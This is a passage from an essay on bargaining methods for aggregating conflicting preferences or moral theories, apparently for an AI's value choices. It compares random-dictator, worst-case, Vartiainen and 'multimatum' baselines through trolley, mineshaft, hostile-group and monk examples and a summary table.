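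Some decisions can't be split into shares. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine that you could save two strangers from a runaway trolley by pushing a man in front of it. You give 10% credence to a theory that requires pushing him and 90% to one that forbids it. Dangling his legs over the track would save one stranger, but it would still violate the second theory. An AI would face the same difficulty with any rule that has to be the same for everybody.

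Separate spending can also be worse than doing nothing. In another of their examples, 10 giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and there is only enough time to block one shaft completely. You are undecided between a theory that would save the canaries and one that would save the giraffes. If you split the bricks equally between the theories, and so between the shafts, all the animals die. If you block neither shaft, six giraffes and 12 canaries survive.

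This matters less if separate spending is only a fallback, because it is worth avoiding according to both theories. With equal weights, Nash bargaining leads to blocking neither shaft, whether it starts from that fallback or from the random-dictator baseline.

Vartiainen's method does not require anyone to choose a fallback. Its reference point is where Nash's formula would lead if the parties started from the agreement and tried to lose as much as possible. This point is always on the boundary of the feasible set, so adding terrible options can move it outward.

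Given the two groups' exponents and the option of wasting the resources, the reference point in the hostile example is a 49.5% chance of hell and otherwise nothing for anyone. Bargaining from that point gives the hostile group all the resources. Anyone applying the method to humanity would also have to extend it beyond two parties.

The parties can even bargain without a disagreement point. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, score each policy for each party by the fraction of all possible policies that the party likes no better. They then choose the policy that maximizes the lower of the two parties' scores. The parties can reach this policy without telling anyone their preferences. One proposes a set of policies, and the other either picks from it or replies with a set at least as large, from which the first must choose.

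These scores use only rankings, so Ben's dislike of gambles wouldn't matter if he and Ana were choosing among guaranteed divisions. But the scores depend on how many policies of each kind there are. Suppose the policies run from ordinary people having everything, through the hostile group having everything, to increasingly severe hells, with the hells making up two-thirds of the range. The two sides rank these policies in opposite orders, so the compromise is the policy halfway along, which is a hell. The method also gives both sides equal weight, however many people are on each.

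Generosity is a disadvantage here too. Echenique and Núñez consider two players dividing a dollar, each of whom dislikes having less than the other and feels some guilt about having more. If both still want more than half despite this guilt, the one who feels guiltier gets the smaller share.

### Four tests

The baselines that rely only on utilities all reward hostility in this example because utility scales have no fixed zero or unit. For ordinary people, we can set hell at 0 and having all the resources at 1, which puts having nothing at about 0.99.

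In another case, 1% of people are monks who would turn the whole world into a monastery if they ruled, which would be the worst outcome for everyone else. A single quiet valley would satisfy the monks half as much as the whole world, and the others would lose about 1% of what is at stake for them by giving it up. The utilities are the same as in the zealots' case, so any method that uses only utilities must treat the two cases alike.

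If bargaining starts from the worst-case baseline, the monks are certain to get their valley, but the zealots are also certain to get all the resources. Starting from the lottery limits the zealots to 3% of the resources but leaves the monks with only a 3% chance of getting their valley. To help the monks without rewarding the zealots, a designer needs information that isn't in the utilities, such as a floor or a rule about which wishes count.

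The table below compares the baselines on four tests, and none passes all four. A baseline needs no outside facts if it follows from the parties' utilities, their weights and the possible outcomes. It resists hostile parties if the hostile 1% gets no more than 1% of the resources. It is neutral on risk if Ben gets 50 of the 100 units despite his caution. It passes the last test if it stays the same when we add an option that nobody would choose, like the rat experiment in Abdullah's case.

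| Baseline | Needs no outside facts | Resists hostile parties | Neutral on risk | Unaffected by options nobody would choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | Yes | No (3%) | No (36.9 units) | Yes |
| Random dictatorship with a floor | No | Yes (1%), unless the hostile group would enjoy an empty world | Partly (44.9 units with a floor of 10) | Yes |
| Random dictatorship with Cederborg's rule | No | Yes (1%), for harm to people the AI serves | No (36.9 units) | Yes |
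| Repeated random dictatorship | Yes | No (3%) | No (37.0 units) | Yes |
| Nothing for anyone | No | Yes (1%), unless the hostile group would enjoy an empty world | No (33.3 units) | Yes |
| Worst case among all options | Yes | No (100%) | No (33.3 units) | No |
| Worst case on the Pareto frontier | Yes | No (100%) | No (33.3 units) | Yes |
| Equal shares of resources | No | Only if nobody may use a share against others | Yes (50 units) | Yes |
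| Vartiainen's reference point | Yes | No (100%) | No (33.3 units) | No |
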